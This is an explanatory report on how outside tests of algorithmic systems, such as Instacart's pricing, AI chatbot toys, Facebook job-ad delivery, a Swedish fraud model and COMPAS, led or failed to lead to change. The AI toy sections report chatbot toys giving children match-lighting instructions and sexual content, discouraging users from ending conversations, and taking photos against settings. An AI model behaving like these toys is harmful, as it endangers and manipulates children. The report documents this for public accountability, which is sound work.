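The findings came out on 9 December 2025, and within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Reuters reported on 17 December that the commission was investigating the company, and Quartz reported that Instacart's shares fell about 10% on the news. The commission would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press.

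On 22 December, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and both retailers and food brands can still test promotions on shoppers.

A $60 million settlement between Instacart and the commission, announced four days earlier, concerned delivery that Instacart had advertised as free and subscriptions that customers had not knowingly agreed to. It did not result from the test. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart denied wrongdoing.

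The commission has not announced any outcome of the investigation that Reuters described. In October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026) pointed out in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that this is a market study, not an accusation. The companies have 45 days to reply, so the first answers are due around mid-December.

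The study is mainly about pricing based on personal data, which the volunteers had found no sign of. An enforcement policy that the commission proposed in August 2026 has the same focus. According to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026), the commission conceded in the policy that Congress had not authorised it to prohibit personalised pricing "in all circumstances". Randomised tests like Instacart's seem to fall outside the policy, so shoppers are relying mostly on Instacart's promise not to bring the tests back.

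### Talking toys in the United States

The Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, has published a report on dangerous toys for 40 years, mainly about choking hazards and lead. In 2025 the report covered toys with built-in AI chatbots for the first time. PIRG's researchers talked to four of these toys, marketed for children aged 3 to 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider.

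A teddy bear called Kumma did worst. Combs (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. PIRG, quoted by FlowingData (2025), also said that one toy introduced sexual ideas the testers had not brought up, and that two toys sometimes discouraged testers from ending the conversation.

Examples like these don't show how often a system fails, but the failure rate matters less for a teddy bear than for a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, because few parents would accept even one such conversation.

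Kumma, a toy bear made by the Singaporean company FoloToy, used OpenAI's technology. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys and carried out a safety audit. Kumma was back on sale within weeks. When PIRG tested it again, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Few testers go back to check a repair, and without the second test parents would have had to rely on FoloToy's own account.

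OpenAI could act within days because FoloToy's toy depended on its model and OpenAI did not have to prove a breach of the law. But OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension, so outsiders can't tell what FoloToy had to do to regain access.

After one toy bear was fixed, PIRG's 2026 tests still found other toys that gave sexually explicit information or dangerous advice. One took photographs although the testers had switched on a setting meant to prevent it. On 23 November 2026, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon had removed most of them by early December, but eBay had not.

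Amazon's removals did not closely follow the test results. They included toys from Miko, even though PIRG had noted improvements in the Miko 3 robot. Miko said PIRG's report had named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards. If a company loses its listing whether or not its toy does well in tests, it has less reason to make the toy safer. But Amazon could remove the whole category in days, while testing every toy would have taken months.

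Lawmakers took the strongest public action. California adopted a four-year ban on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting in January 2027. New York adopted a five-year ban for children 12 and under, starting in February 2027. No American safety authority is known to have recalled Kumma.

### Talking toys in the United Kingdom

The British case began when an adult tester from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children spoke to a plush rabbit as if she were a young child. The toy gave sexual replies, including a suggestion that a child could consent to sexual touching. The group also counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

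The newspaper Byline Times took the findings to the government and the retailers. Amazon then began removing the rabbit, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*. The government said it was "urgently investigating".

Three weeks later, another campaign group, Set@16, complained that the rabbit had been off sale for only about 48 hours. By then, 52 members of both houses of Parliament had signed a letter asking the business secretary to use existing powers to stop sales until the toys were proven safe. Mortimer (2026) reported both developments in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*. In early December, Alliance 4 Children was still complaining that the government had not used its powers.

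A BBC test published the same week as the Byline Times article shows why enforcement can be difficult. When a reporter asked a £75 toy rabbit to define the word "sexual", the toy apparently misheard her, replied that it couldn't help with killing her and told her to call the emergency services. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, industry insiders and several companies, but could not find out who made it. An authority that could not identify the manufacturer would have to act against the sellers, who can easily relist the toy under another name.

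### Job advertisements on Facebook

In 2021 Global Witness, an international campaign group, tested Facebook by buying advertisements for four jobs in the UK. It asked Facebook to show them to adults and get as many clicks as possible, but otherwise let Facebook's software choose the audience. It took its results from the figures that Facebook gives every advertiser.

| Job advertised | Who saw the advertisement |
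|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| Pilot | 75% men |
| Psychologist | 77% women |

The test was simple but well designed. A general surplus of men among Facebook's users could explain the first result but not the second, because Global Witness used the same settings for both. Meta, which owns Facebook, could hardly dispute figures from its own system. The test doesn't show exactly why the audiences differed. The software probably uses past behaviour to predict who will click, and shows mechanics' jobs to men because men have clicked on similar advertisements before.

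Global Witness also submitted one advertisement that excluded women and another that excluded people over 55. Facebook approved both, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them.

Global Witness later repeated the delivery test in other countries, including France and the Netherlands, and again found large differences between men and women. In 2023, it and local women's rights groups complained to authorities in both countries. Meta replied that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This addresses the complaint about excluding women, but not the main finding. In the delivery test, the advertiser had not chosen a gender, and Facebook's own software produced the difference.

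The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex. The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, describing Meta's system as indirect discrimination. This means a rule or system can be unlawful because it disadvantages one sex, even if nobody intended it to. The testers therefore did not need to see the algorithm or prove its designers' intent.

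One ruling took about 20 months and the other about 28, and neither was binding. The French body made recommendations and gave Meta three months to say what it would do. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. Neither ruling is known to have changed how Facebook distributes job advertisements in Europe, but an applicant or a women's organisation could still rely on them in court.

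American authorities had already used binding powers to obtain more from Meta. In 2022, Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system that reduces differences between the audience an advertiser targets and the audience that sees the advertisement. It later said it would extend the system to job advertisements in the United States. A technical remedy was therefore available well before the Dutch and French rulings.

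### Sweden's model for finding benefit fraud

In Sweden, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* used records to examine a machine-learning model at the social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan. The agency used the model to choose which parents to investigate for fraud after they claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The two organizations had to rely on records because a test like Global Witness's would have meant submitting invented benefit claims and risking prosecution.

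Försäkringskassan refused to explain how the model worked. The reporters instead got figures from the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate, the public body that oversees the agency. The figures covered about 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, some of them chosen at random. The reporters needed this random group to learn how often people the model had not picked had also made wrongful claims.

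In November 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. Many of those selected had done nothing wrong. The figures were seven years old, which made them weaker evidence about the model in its current form, but only the agency could have supplied newer ones.

Försäkringskassan replied that the model complied with the law, that a human always made the final decision and that publishing the details would help people cheat. The last point is reasonable for the exact factors in the model, but the agency could have published error rates for each group without helping anyone cheat. Human review is only a partial answer, because parents who are cleared have still been investigated and may have waited longer for their money.

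The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case that November because the risks had ended. It did not rule on whether the model had been lawful. Closing the case this way was quick for the parents, but it left other agencies with similar models without guidance and would not prevent Försäkringskassan from introducing a new one.

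In 2018, the inspectorate had itself criticised the model for treating groups unequally. It had good data and official standing, but the agency disputed its analysis and kept using the model.

### Two findings that led to little or nothing

ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, was sound, but no supervisory authority acted on it. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime in the following two years. They published their data and code, and other researchers reproduced the main figures.

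The closest thing to an official response came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court in July 2016, two months after the audit was published. Ruling on a defendant's appeal that began before the audit, the court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS if they received a written warning about its limits, including doubts about how it rated minorities. Courts elsewhere also kept using the program.

There are several likely reasons. No American regulator was responsible for the fairness of software used in sentencing. The program's buyers were public authorities themselves, and acting would have meant admitting that they had relied on unfair scores. The developer also had a serious reply, since its scores met a different standard of fairness. This allowed officials who didn't want to act to point to a dispute among experts. Nobody was responsible for deciding which standard should apply in a courtroom,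 although an expert body could have done so.

The other example is the British part of the Facebook case. Global Witness sent its 2021 results to the UK's equality and data protection regulators, and neither is known to have acted against Meta over them. Similar evidence later succeeded in the Netherlands, perhaps partly because the Dutch institute generally has to examine a complaint and give a judgment, whereas the British equality regulator can choose which cases to pursue. Testers with results from several countries should therefore consider complaining first where the authority has to rule on complaints.

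### What the successes have in common

| Test | First practical change | Who made it | Public finding of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instacart | Price tests ended after 13 days | Instacart | None |
| Kumma teddy bear | Sales stopped within days | OpenAI and FoloToy | None |
| British toy rabbit | Removed from sale, reportedly for about 48 hours | Amazon | None so far |
| Facebook job advertisements | None known in Europe | Nobody | Two, neither binding |
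| Swedish fraud model | Withdrawn within a year | Försäkringskassan | None |
| COMPAS | Warnings to judges in Wisconsin | A court | None |

The tests that led to changes named a particular product and found a fault that could be explained in one sentence. The Facebook test did too, so a clear result alone can't explain why some tests led to changes.

How much each organisation stood to lose by giving in probably mattered more. Instacart said that only ten retailers were running price tests, and it could end them without changing the rest of its business. Försäkringskassan could return to choosing cases in other ways. Meta earns its money by predicting which advertisements people will click on, so limiting those predictions would cost it much more. An authority that can only make recommendations is least likely to succeed against a company with that much to lose.

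In each case, another organisation also had power over the one whose system was tested. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access, Amazon could remove a seller's listing and IMY could have ordered Försäkringskassan to stop. When a product's maker is small or impossible to find, testers may get faster results by sending their evidence to its suppliers and retailers as well as to an authority.

These patterns are tentative because famous cases are a biased sample. Journalists write about tests that changed something, and testers publicize their successes to donors. Suppose outsiders carry out 1,000 sound tests and 20 lead to action. If all 20 and only five of the failures become well known, a reader who knows of those 25 will think that 80% of tests succeed, when the true figure is 2%. The features that successful tests share may also be common among the forgotten failures.

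It is also hard to tell what made Instacart end its pricing experiments. The company attributed the decision to customer feedback. In Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), the group's leader credited research, public outcry and the threat of action by the Federal Trade Commission. All of these came within 13 days, along with letters from Congress and the fall in Instacart's share price, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects. Instacart might have ended the tests even if the commission had done nothing.

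Amazon's removal of AI toys has even more possible causes. Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) linked it to PIRG's tests, tests by NBC News and the campaigners' letter. *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026), by the Atlanta television station WSB-TV, linked it to the station's own reporting. New York's governor had also signed the state's ban about a week earlier, and the Christmas shopping season was under way.

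The Swedish case is the best evidence that an authority made a difference. Försäkringskassan kept the model for at least six months after the newspaper reports and withdrew it only once IMY was inspecting it. But the agency may have withdrawn it to prepare for the AI Act's stricter rules on welfare systems, and IMY might never have looked at the model without the reporters.

Better evidence would have to include tests that led to no action. If authorities published a yearly list of the outside tests they received, with the date, the subject and what they did about each one, researchers could compare the tests that led to action with those that did not. The list could leave out company names while a case was open.
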